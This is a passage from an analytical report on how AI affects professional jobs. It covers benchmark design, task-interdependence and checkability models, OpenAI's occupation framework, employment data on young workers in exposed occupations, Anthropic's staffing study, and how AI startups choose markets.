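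Test designers also decide how hard a test is at first. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models of autumn 2026 would solve less than a fifth of the time, which was sensible because a test on which every model scores 85% can't tell them apart. APEX-Agents had done something similar, using language models to help make its tasks harder, but for models from about a year earlier. The score on APEX-Agents rose from 30% to 75.5% between February and September. A high score on an old test and a low one on a new test may therefore reflect the tests' ages more than the difficulty of the profession. Neither score shows what share of ordinary legal work is as hard as the tasks the designers kept.

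GDPx also has few tasks per domain, about 19 on average, and a single company, Chakra, supplied the legal ones. If about 19 of the tasks are legal, a model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 15% on similar tasks. It might do much better on legal work that Chakra didn't choose.

The companies that write these tests also have a commercial interest in the results. Model developers benefit from high scores, while Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and many of SemiAnalysis' partners sell expert-written tasks and have more to sell if models still fail at professional work. These interests don't prove that a score is wrong, but a data company has little reason to publish a test of law that models pass easily.

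### Which domains come first

Because of these differences, nobody can rank professions by comparing scores from separate tests. Each of Mercor's own figures comes from a different set of tasks, and a slightly harder set could reverse their apparent order, in which agents do best at banking, law and consulting, then software engineering, then accounting. Comparisons are safer within one test, where the same models face the same graders.

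AI does well on software and data analysis in tests. In Epoch's tests, models were strongest on clearly defined tasks of this kind, and coding is among the freelance work that agents can finish in minutes. METR finds that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. This may be partly because software is unusually easy to check, which helps both the agent and its developer. Computer occupations also have the highest average exposure score (β) of any group.

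AI is further behind in design, video, audio and 3D work, although the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. Agents struggle to use professional graphics programs and to notice when their own pictures look wrong. They now answer many two-hour legal questions correctly but still fail on most commissioned design projects. The β scores did not predict this gap, since they rated paralegals and graphic designers as equally exposed. Some of the gap comes from differences in grading, but the Center's descriptions of the failures suggest that much of it is real.

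AI's performance in law and finance is harder to judge. Agents do well on bounded questions with clear instructions but rarely finish the hardest assignments without a mistake, and no test yet shows how much of a law firm's or a bank's work is of each kind. In Epoch's test, models generally did worse when they had to decide what mattered, as in designing an experiment or interpreting its result. Lawyers make the same kind of decision when they choose which claims to bring, as do accountants when they choose which transactions to examine more closely.

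## Why some exposed jobs change sooner than others

Bookkeeping clerks and accountants work on the same accounts, and both jobs score above 0.5 on β. Yet BLS projects that the number of clerks will fall by 6% over the decade to 2034 while the number of accountants and auditors grows by 5%, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Clerks score higher, but the score alone can't explain why one job is projected to shrink and the other to grow. That depends on how a job's tasks fit together, which ones are left for people, how easily someone can check the AI's work, who is responsible for it, and whether customers buy more when the service gets cheaper.

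### When the remaining tasks matter more

β is a weighted sum, so it treats tasks as separate: speeding up one has no effect on the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume instead that a job consists of essential tasks whose qualities multiply. The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer and refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One bad component can ruin a product whose other parts are excellent.

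A worker divides a fixed number of hours among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend that time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence.

Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the four qualities multiplied together. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If a machine can do one task as well as a person who spends 10 hours on it, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and the value rises to about 23,700.

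The same arithmetic shows how good the machine has to be before it is worth giving it the next task:

| Task handed over | The machine must match a person who spends |
|---|---|
| First | 4.2 hours on it |
| Second | 5.9 hours |
| Third | 10 hours |
| Fourth | 40 hours |

As more tasks are automated, a machine has to be better to replace the worker on the next one, because the worker improves at the tasks that remain. But the example ignores the machine's price and the worker's wage. A firm that could save a whole salary by automating the last task would accept a worse machine for it.

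Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, and that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of their job. They also find that automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together, so a job may barely change while AI improves steadily, then change a lot at once. Gans is less sure about wages once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, because the worker's contribution may be worth more but the firm no longer depends on it.

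How soon a job changes also depends on whether AI can do consecutive tasks. O\*NET's list for paralegals includes requesting, reviewing and summarising records. If AI can do only the reviewing, a person has to hand over the records, take back the result and write the summary. AI that can do all three tasks can run them as one block. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs this way and finds that the gains arrive only once AI is good enough to make longer blocks worthwhile.

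The focus mechanism works only if workers have some tasks left over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who can then spend the time on other work. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested the idea with résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm and compared the applications' uses with each occupation's O\*NET tasks. They then measured the average exposure of each occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them.

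Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways. To isolate AI's effect, Hampole and colleagues used some firms' long history of hiring from universities that later produced many AI graduates. These firms could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5%. An equal rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks increased the share by about 7.5%, offsetting roughly half of the loss. The data mostly predate generative AI. A chatbot that can write, search and code probably affects more of a job's tasks than earlier tools did, which would make the offset smaller.

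### Which tasks are left

AI also changes who is qualified for a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start with two kinds of American clerk whose work computers transformed:

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

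Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks no longer had to do the filing and basic arithmetic, which left them with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more after adjusting for inflation. Inventory clerks still did the counting and stocking, but computers took over the tracking and price calculations, which had required training. More people could then do the work, and inflation-adjusted pay fell.

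The argument assumes that a worker who can do an expert task can also do the easier ones, but not vice versa, and that each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in the job. If a firm can split the job in two, the second assumption fails and the prediction may be wrong.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used rare words specific to a field. They found that when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. They acknowledge another plausible reason for the decline of accounting clerks, that each clerk became more productive and firms didn't need much more bookkeeping. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand grows strongly when prices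 fall.

The theory predicts that the same AI tool can have opposite effects on two people. Routine coding is a minor task for a senior software engineer but the core of a junior's job, so AI that writes code may raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's. Diagnosis is among a doctor's most expert tasks, and Autor and Thompson expect that AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners take on work that the rules now often reserve for doctors. β can't distinguish these cases. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) concludes that which tasks AI automates matters as much as how many.

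### How easily someone can check the work

Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. When mistakes matter, it largely determines how much time AI saves.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and AI can do it almost instantly but gets it right only 80% of the time. The person checks every result, catches every mistake and redoes the faulty work by hand. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average time is 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 32 minutes, just short of the 50% saving that β requires. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, and the person would be faster without AI.

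*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice but lets the person decide how thoroughly to check. Obvious errors are easy to find, but deeper checks take more work because the person may have to redo a calculation, compare outside sources or consult an expert. A worker in a hurry therefore has a reason to stop after checking for obvious errors, even if the employer would prefer a full check.

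*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI as taking over a task only if people can afford to check the output as well as produce it. The cost of checking depends on how soon the results come in, how experienced the checker is and what else the checker could be doing. A partner in a venture capital firm can read an AI's investment recommendation in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether it was right, and the partner is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Checking may also get more expensive even as AI makes it quicker, if experts' pay rises faster than their checking speeds up.

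*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) combines checkability with how new the work is:

| | Software can check the result | A person has to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Fixing ordinary bugs: the agent can work alone | Standard reports: a person reviews what the agent writes |
| New work | Inventing an algorithm that has a set of tests: the agent can correct itself, but a person still has to specify what is wanted | Frontier research or product strategy: a person has to specify the work and check it |

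In this model, routine work that software can check needs about the same small amount of human effort however large the project is. For all other work, the effort grows in proportion to the project's size. For new work, better checking can reduce that effort but not eliminate it, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is. Programming includes a lot of routine work that software can check, and some startups look for this kind of work when they choose a field.

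Cheap drafts can also overwhelm the people who check them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of drafts that a team can check as

$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}$$

where $G$ is the number of drafts, $V$ is the time people have for checking, $\kappa$ is the time each draft needs from a person, and $m$ is the share of the checking that software can do. Take a law firm where senior lawyers have 40 hours a week for checking memos, each memo needs half an hour, and software can do a fifth of the checking, such as confirming that the cited cases exist. The lawyers can check all of 80 memos. If AI doubles the number to 160, the share falls to 60%, and at 320 it is 40%. The formula doesn't cover how many of the unchecked memos contain mistakes. But the firm would have to hire more reviewers, leave drafts unused or send out work that nobody has fully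 checked.

### Who has to answer for it

Court reporters scored very high for exposure in 2023, but in most jurisdictions the law still requires a person to certify each transcript (Richmond, 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*). That requirement protects the job in the near term, even if the person no longer types anything.

Accountants have a similar protection. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that banks and regulators rely on, and is legally liable for it. Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, but the United States still employs 1.6 million of them. Silicon Continent attributes the contrast with bookkeeping clerks to how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Recording transactions is easy to separate, but a signature is hard to separate from the judgement behind it, because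 even if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, someone still has to take the blame for a mistake.

Travel agents had no such protection. Once customers could book flights online, agents lost that task, and employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents plan expensive trips and charge for the planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, which fits Autor and Thompson's prediction for a job that loses its simpler tasks.

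A job can also be hard to split because nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up. Silicon Continent describes a large customer service company in Hangzhou that has used a specialised model for two years and still needs human agents. A routine call can turn into a delicate one, and a senior manager there thought constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much.

Richmond notes that many people still prefer to talk to a human, even though AI may already be able to do nearly everything a remote customer service representative does. Buyers also pay extra for some goods because others can't have them. In an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel that Silicon Continent describes, this premium fell by half when a machine had made the item.

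All of these constraints can weaken. Utah suspended enforcement of one law for Doctronic, and customers may get used to talking to software. Even where a role still requires a licence, the number of people in it can fall. If each accountant can sign twice as many audits and clients don't want more audits, the profession will need fewer accountants.

### What happens when the work gets cheaper

If AI halves the time for tasks that take up 60% of a job's hours, each unit of work, such as one tax return, takes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 times as long as before. Whether workers lose hours depends on how many more units customers buy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, $e$, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

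If the price falls in step with the time, to 0.7 of its old level, customers buy $0.7^{-e}$ times as much. Total hours, as a fraction of the old total, are therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.7^{-e} = 0.7^{\,1-e}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5, hours fall by 16%. At 1 they don't change, and at 1.5 they rise by 20%.

The price falls in step only if labour is the only cost, hourly pay stays the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. If pay makes up half of the price and the other costs don't change, the price falls only to 0.85. And if firms keep the saving as profit, it doesn't fall at all. The change in hours is then very different:

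| Elasticity | Price falls to 0.7 | Price falls to 0.85 | Price doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% fewer hours | 24% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 1 | No change | 18% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 1.5 | 20% more | 11% fewer | 30% fewer |

With the price at 0.85, the elasticity has to reach about 2.2 before hours stop falling. Growth in demand can therefore save jobs, but demand has to grow more than the simple formula predicts.

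The calculation also assumes that workers use the freed time to produce more. If they produce better work instead, as in the focus mechanism, hours may not fall even if sales don't rise. The elasticity may also change as the price falls. Households that start paying for a tax adviser at $200 may not want two at $20. Finally, the calculation assumes that the same occupation supplies the extra output, which travel agents didn't do when customers started booking for themselves.

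Demand for tutoring could grow if AI made it cheaper, since the tutor's time makes up most of the price and many families want a tutor but can't afford one. But those families may turn to a chatbot instead, and tutors would then gain nothing from the extra demand. Demand for firefighting would not grow in the same way, because a lower price wouldn't change the number of fires.

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, estimates that the median European occupation has an elasticity of about 0.7. If prices fell in proportion to the time saving above, hours would fall by about 10%. However, the estimate comes from a language model rather than records of how customers responded to price changes.

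### OpenAI's framework

Richmond's US and EU reports, both published by OpenAI, combine several of these factors to sort occupations into groups. The US report appeared in April 2026 and covers 921 occupations with about 148 million jobs, although another passage in it gives 153.7 million. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists three questions about each occupation:

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the tasks?
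2. Is a person still central to delivering the work, supervising it or taking responsibility for it?
3. If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the productivity gain?

Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings answer the first question. For the other two, Richmond had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge each occupation from its description. A person counts as necessary if the job needs physical presence, a licence or legal responsibility, or a relationship such as a teacher's with a class. A mere preference for talking to a human doesn't count.

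Occupations with low exposure fall into the group with less immediate change. An exposed occupation can grow if the extra demand would outweigh the labour saved. Otherwise, it is likely to reorganise if the work needs a person, and faces a higher risk of automation if it doesn't.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Share of EU jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 14% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
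| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 27% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

Richmond uses the groups to show where pressure may appear first, and says explicitly that they are not forecasts of job losses. Reorganising can still lead to fewer jobs.

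The EU report from June 2026 re-estimates human necessity and demand for 2,609 European occupations. The share of jobs with less immediate change ranges from 25% in Luxembourg to 59% in Romania. These differences come from each country's mix of jobs, because the same occupation gets the same label everywhere. The method therefore misses national differences in licensing that might let one country automate a task years before another.

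The US paper, which National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* called "insightful", is a better guide than exposure alone, but the demand estimates are weak. As a check, Richmond cites a study that found an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin. GPT-5.4's estimate for teachers was about half that, between 0.3 and 0.45, yet Richmond describes the estimates as largely consistent with the literature. The group of jobs that could grow depends on these estimates more than any other group does.

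OpenAI's documents are also inconsistent in places. The US report lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should put them in the group that could grow, but the accompanying article uses them as an example of a job that will reorganise. The EU report cites travel agents as a case where lower prices expand demand, although online booking cut the number of agents in the United States by more than half.

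Richmond's main check against real behaviour is that people use ChatGPT more in the jobs at higher risk, where it covers 23.8% of working time, than in the jobs with less immediate change, where it covers 6.4%. But AI could speed up 90.0% of working time in the first group and only 27.4% in the second. So people use ChatGPT for about 26% of the time it could help with in the high-risk jobs and 23% in the low-change jobs. This share is highest, at 31%, in the jobs that could grow. The check therefore mostly confirms that people use ChatGPT more where it can do more, which exposure scores already predicted. Unemployment had not followed the groups either, since by early 2026 it had risen most in the jobs with less immediate change.

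The three questions also leave out some of the factors described above, including how easily the work can be checked and whether AI takes the expert or the routine part of a job. Richmond acknowledges that the framework simplifies how tasks fit together, so it may overstate the risk of substitution.

OpenAI sells the technology, so it benefits if governments and employers believe that most exposed jobs will survive it. It also benefits from showing that AI can do a lot of work, so it's hard to tell which way its interests would bias the results. Outsiders can check the exposure ratings, which were public long before the framework, but they can't check the judgements about human necessity and demand without the full prompts and GPT-5.4's answers. The April report left further details of the method to a later technical appendix.

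## Hiring, employment and pay in exposed occupations so far

Payroll, survey and unemployment records now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, long enough to examine whether the occupations with high exposure scores are the ones that are changing. Most researchers again use difference-in-differences, comparing how more and less exposed occupations changed from before late 2022 to after. This removes the effect of any recession or boom that affects both groups equally.

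Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared American workers aged 22 to 25 in this way. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs that young people held in 2022, 89 are left, and there would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall is

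$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%.

Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Movement between the two groups also widens it. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a nursing aide counts twice, as one fewer worker in the exposed group and one more in the other. Young people's total employment fell by only about 2% in these records, although employment at the same firms grew by about 6%.

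The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI and the scores put workers in the right group, and researchers dispute both assumptions.

### Young workers in American records

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. The previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used records to September 2025 and reported a 16% relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. That estimate controlled for shocks that affected a firm's whole staff. The main figure in the August 2026 revision is the 19% shortfall, which is calculated without a statistical model and was 15% in July 2025.

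The new headline is partly a retreat from the earlier one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that after they improved how they match job titles to occupations, the estimates that allow for firm-wide shocks still pointed in the same direction but depended more on technical choices.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often.

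The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude usage records to test whether employment fell more in occupations where people hand tasks to the model (automation). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Augmentation was not associated with lower growth among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth among those over 40. More recent Claude records gave similar results for automation but mixed results for augmentation.

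*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar result from government records, comparing combinations of industry and state. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of these combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. However, some employers may have held back because they expected better tools.

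Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their test would detect a widening of the gap by about one percentage point. It would therefore have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would have doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a smaller change.

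It could also miss people who have never had a job, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the drop is 14% from 2022 and only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no drop. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

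### Europe

*Across the Atlantic*, an MIT study by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, compared large firms in the United States and the European Union using online résumés up to October 2025. It sorted workers by seniority rather than age and based its exposure scores on the tone of news coverage about AI and each task. After 2022, early-career employment fell in both regions, and it fell more in the more exposed groups. Once the study adjusted for firm-wide shocks, the declines were about the same size in both regions.

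This weakens explanations specific to the United States, such as a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. The pandemic and rising interest rates also affected Europe, so explanations based on them remain possible.

Bagnoli and colleagues found different changes at different levels of seniority within the same occupation, which occupation-wide averages hide. They also report that studies of single countries disagree. Kauhanen, Maliranta and Nurmi (2024) found hardly any difference between more and less exposed occupations in Finland in the first two years after ChatGPT, while Klein Teeselink (2025) found that British firms had cut junior hiring.

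Researchers can also compare firms by what they do with AI, which avoids relying on ratings of how exposed each task is. *Execution and Evaluation* summarises a résumé-based comparison between firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI and firms that didn't. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at the firms that advertised had fallen by about 9% relative to the others because of slower hiring, while senior employment showed no break. Firms that recruit AI integrators differ from others in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline either.

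### Growth in exposed jobs, and trouble before ChatGPT

*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that employment grew more in occupations more exposed to AI. On the fitted trend, employment fell by about 2.6% between 2017–19 and the period from January 2023 to June 2026 in occupations with an exposure score of 0, and rose by 9.3% in those with a score of 3.5. Nearly all of the gain went to men, whose employment grew by 17.8% at the higher score, compared with 0.5% for women.

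These figures are consistent with the payroll results because Pew counts workers of all ages, and experienced workers in exposed jobs are doing well in ADP's records too. Pew's analysis leaves out 2020 to 2022, so it can't show how much of the growth came before ChatGPT.

Timing is a more serious problem for the claim that AI is the cause. Frank and colleagues estimated the chance that a worker in each occupational group was claiming unemployment insurance in each month from 2015 to October 2025. People in exposed occupations are usually much less likely to claim than people in jobs such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters since 2023. The risk for exposed workers then levelled off, though it should have kept rising if AI were the cause.

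Unemployment insurance claims are a poor measure of a hiring slump because new graduates often don't qualify, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and these gaps also opened before late 2022. That timing makes it harder to argue that AI caused the whole decline. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can't explain a decline that also reached office support and engineering.

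The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a related argument that AI probably isn't driving the rise in youth unemployment, because unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. This inference is weaker because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among occupations that don't need a degree, including clerical ones.

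### What could create the gap, or hide one

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. If higher borrowing costs did the most harm to firms that hire programmers and analysts, a comparison starting in November 2022 would wrongly attribute that harm to AI. Frank and colleagues found that the narrowing in unemployment risk tracks the Fed's rate. The apparent effect of ChatGPT was large when they left out the interest rate, but once they included it, exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. However, the period of high rates overlaps almost completely with the period since ChatGPT's launch, so any model has little data with which to separate their effects.

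Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. Their sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not apply well to office work. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment to monetary policy. A better argument against interest rates as the main cause is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

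Firms also hired heavily for remote-friendly work during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it since. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points, and overhiring can't easily account for the 17 points beyond the earlier rise.

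Education makes the most difference. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
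| All three | −8.0 |

The smaller figures are better estimates if graduates' prospects got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. With all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant, but the range of uncertainty is about −19 to +3, so the data don't rule out the full effect.

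Mistakes in the exposure scores can bias the result in either direction. Random mistakes hide an effect. Suppose AI really opened a 20-point gap between two groups of equal size, but the scores put a fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured gap would be

$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 20 = 12$$

points. Systematic mistakes can create an effect. Most scores are high for office work, so they pick up anything else that happens to office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, including Felten's and Copilot's, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% each time. This is reassuring about random mistakes but not about a fault that the scores share.

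The ADP sample has too many large firms, and its workers are more exposed than the national average. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The true national gap may be well below the headline figure.

### Pay

Employers appear to have adjusted hiring more than pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by exposure or age. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of total pay in the well-paid jobs with the highest exposure scores, so any cuts to them wouldn't show up.

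Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have linked surveys of workers to administrative records, which lets them compare the earnings of chatbot users and non-users. In a second wave of similar Danish data, summarised by Frank and colleagues, almost everyone in workplaces that support chatbots uses them, but there is no measurable effect on earnings. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Frank and colleagues also cite an American survey linked to administrative data, which showed small positive effects on wages and no decline in job openings in exposed occupations.

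In their own study, they used university syllabi to measure how much of a graduate's coursework overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found their first jobs faster and earned more in them if they entered highly exposed occupations. The salaries are a data company's estimates rather than records of what people earned, so the finding on search time is probably more reliable.

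The lack of movement in pay has at least two explanations. Employers are slow to change salaries, so they may have cut hiring first. Or the rises and falls in pay that Autor and Thompson predict may be cancelling out in the average.

### Anthropic's own workforce

National data are slow to show what happens at firms that use AI heavily. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), with Massenkoff and McCrory among its authors. It reports that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff while its use of AI agents has grown rapidly. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in engineering, sales and contract processing, and individual employees produced more as they took up new tools.

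According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

But Anthropic also tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, it now has about twice as many junior technical employees as before. Their number has probably grown even though their share has shrunk, whereas at an established firm with stable headcount, a smaller share would mean fewer junior employees. A famous, fast-growing company can also attract experienced people easily, so some of the shift might have happened without AI.

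In the study, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise, which favours experienced applicants.

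Anthropic sells the agents, and investors and customers have reason to pay more for a product that replaces junior staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. The Guardian also noted that Anthropic could list its shares as soon as November. McCrory was more cautious about the economy as a whole. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted McCrory as seeing no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far, with unemployment at 4.2% in June.

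### Which occupations show a signal

Software developers and customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 show the clearest signs of change. Both occupations rank near the top of most exposure measures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in them fell for young workers but held steady for older ones. Employment of young nursing aides, whose work is mostly physical, did not fall.

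The estimated gap for young workers stayed almost the same when the researchers left out all computer occupations. It also appeared among jobs that people can't do from home, the more exposed of which include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In occupations with few graduates, it extended to workers up to the age of 30. These results are for groups of occupations, so they don't establish that AI is shrinking each of these jobs.

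Unemployment claims rose in a different set of occupations. Frank and colleagues found large increases in computer, office support, business and finance, and engineering occupations, but these began before ChatGPT's release. In a few states, including California and Washington, claims in computer occupations also rose after the release. Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. An effect of AI would appear first in states like these, which have a large technology industry, but that industry had also hired the most during the pandemic.

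None of these sources shows a comparable decline among experienced workers in exposed occupations, and neither lawyers nor accountants stand out. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* gives a small first hint of a wider change, with ADP's count of workers of all ages in highly exposed occupations 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier.

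## How AI startups choose a domain

Young workers' employment has fallen most clearly in software development and customer service, two of the fields where AI startups first found business customers. *AI Market Clarity*, an essay by Gil, who invests in AI startups, describes coding and customer service tools as the first AI agents businesses adopted. The essay, which predates GPT-5's release in August 2025, also explains why some fields were ready for AI startups and others weren't. The investment firms Madrona and Contrary have published similar lists of what to look for.

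A founder who wants these investors' money needs an answer on most of these points, so the lists are good evidence of what investors seek. Because investors gain when more people start companies, the lists are only weak evidence of what works. One of Gil's successful examples is Harvey, a legal AI company he backed early.

### A good enough model and a large enough wage bill

A startup can't sell a product until its model is good enough to run it. Gil reports that legal tools did not work on GPT-3.5 but took off with GPT-4, and that coding tools such as Cursor were much less useful before Claude 3.5 came out in June 2024. Law became a viable domain even though lawyers' work had not changed. Gil calls this pattern, in which each stronger model opens new markets, the GPT ladder. Commissioned design work still needs a stronger model, since agents fail most of it.

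Gil also thinks founders can win by starting before the model is ready, because they will already have customers and a product when it is. That advice is expensive to follow if the model takes three years to improve instead of one.

Investors also prefer fields where customers spend a lot on staff. Software companies have usually charged per user, but Gil sees AI companies moving towards selling the equivalent of human labour, and gives customer service as an example. To see why, suppose a firm with 100 service agents pays for its software per user. If better software means the firm needs only 60 agents, the supplier loses 40% of its income from that customer. A supplier that charges for each enquiry its AI resolves would earn more as the software improves.

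### Sizing a market

If a supplier is paid out of the labour it saves, the most that all suppliers together could earn in a year is roughly

$$M = N \times w \times s \times c$$

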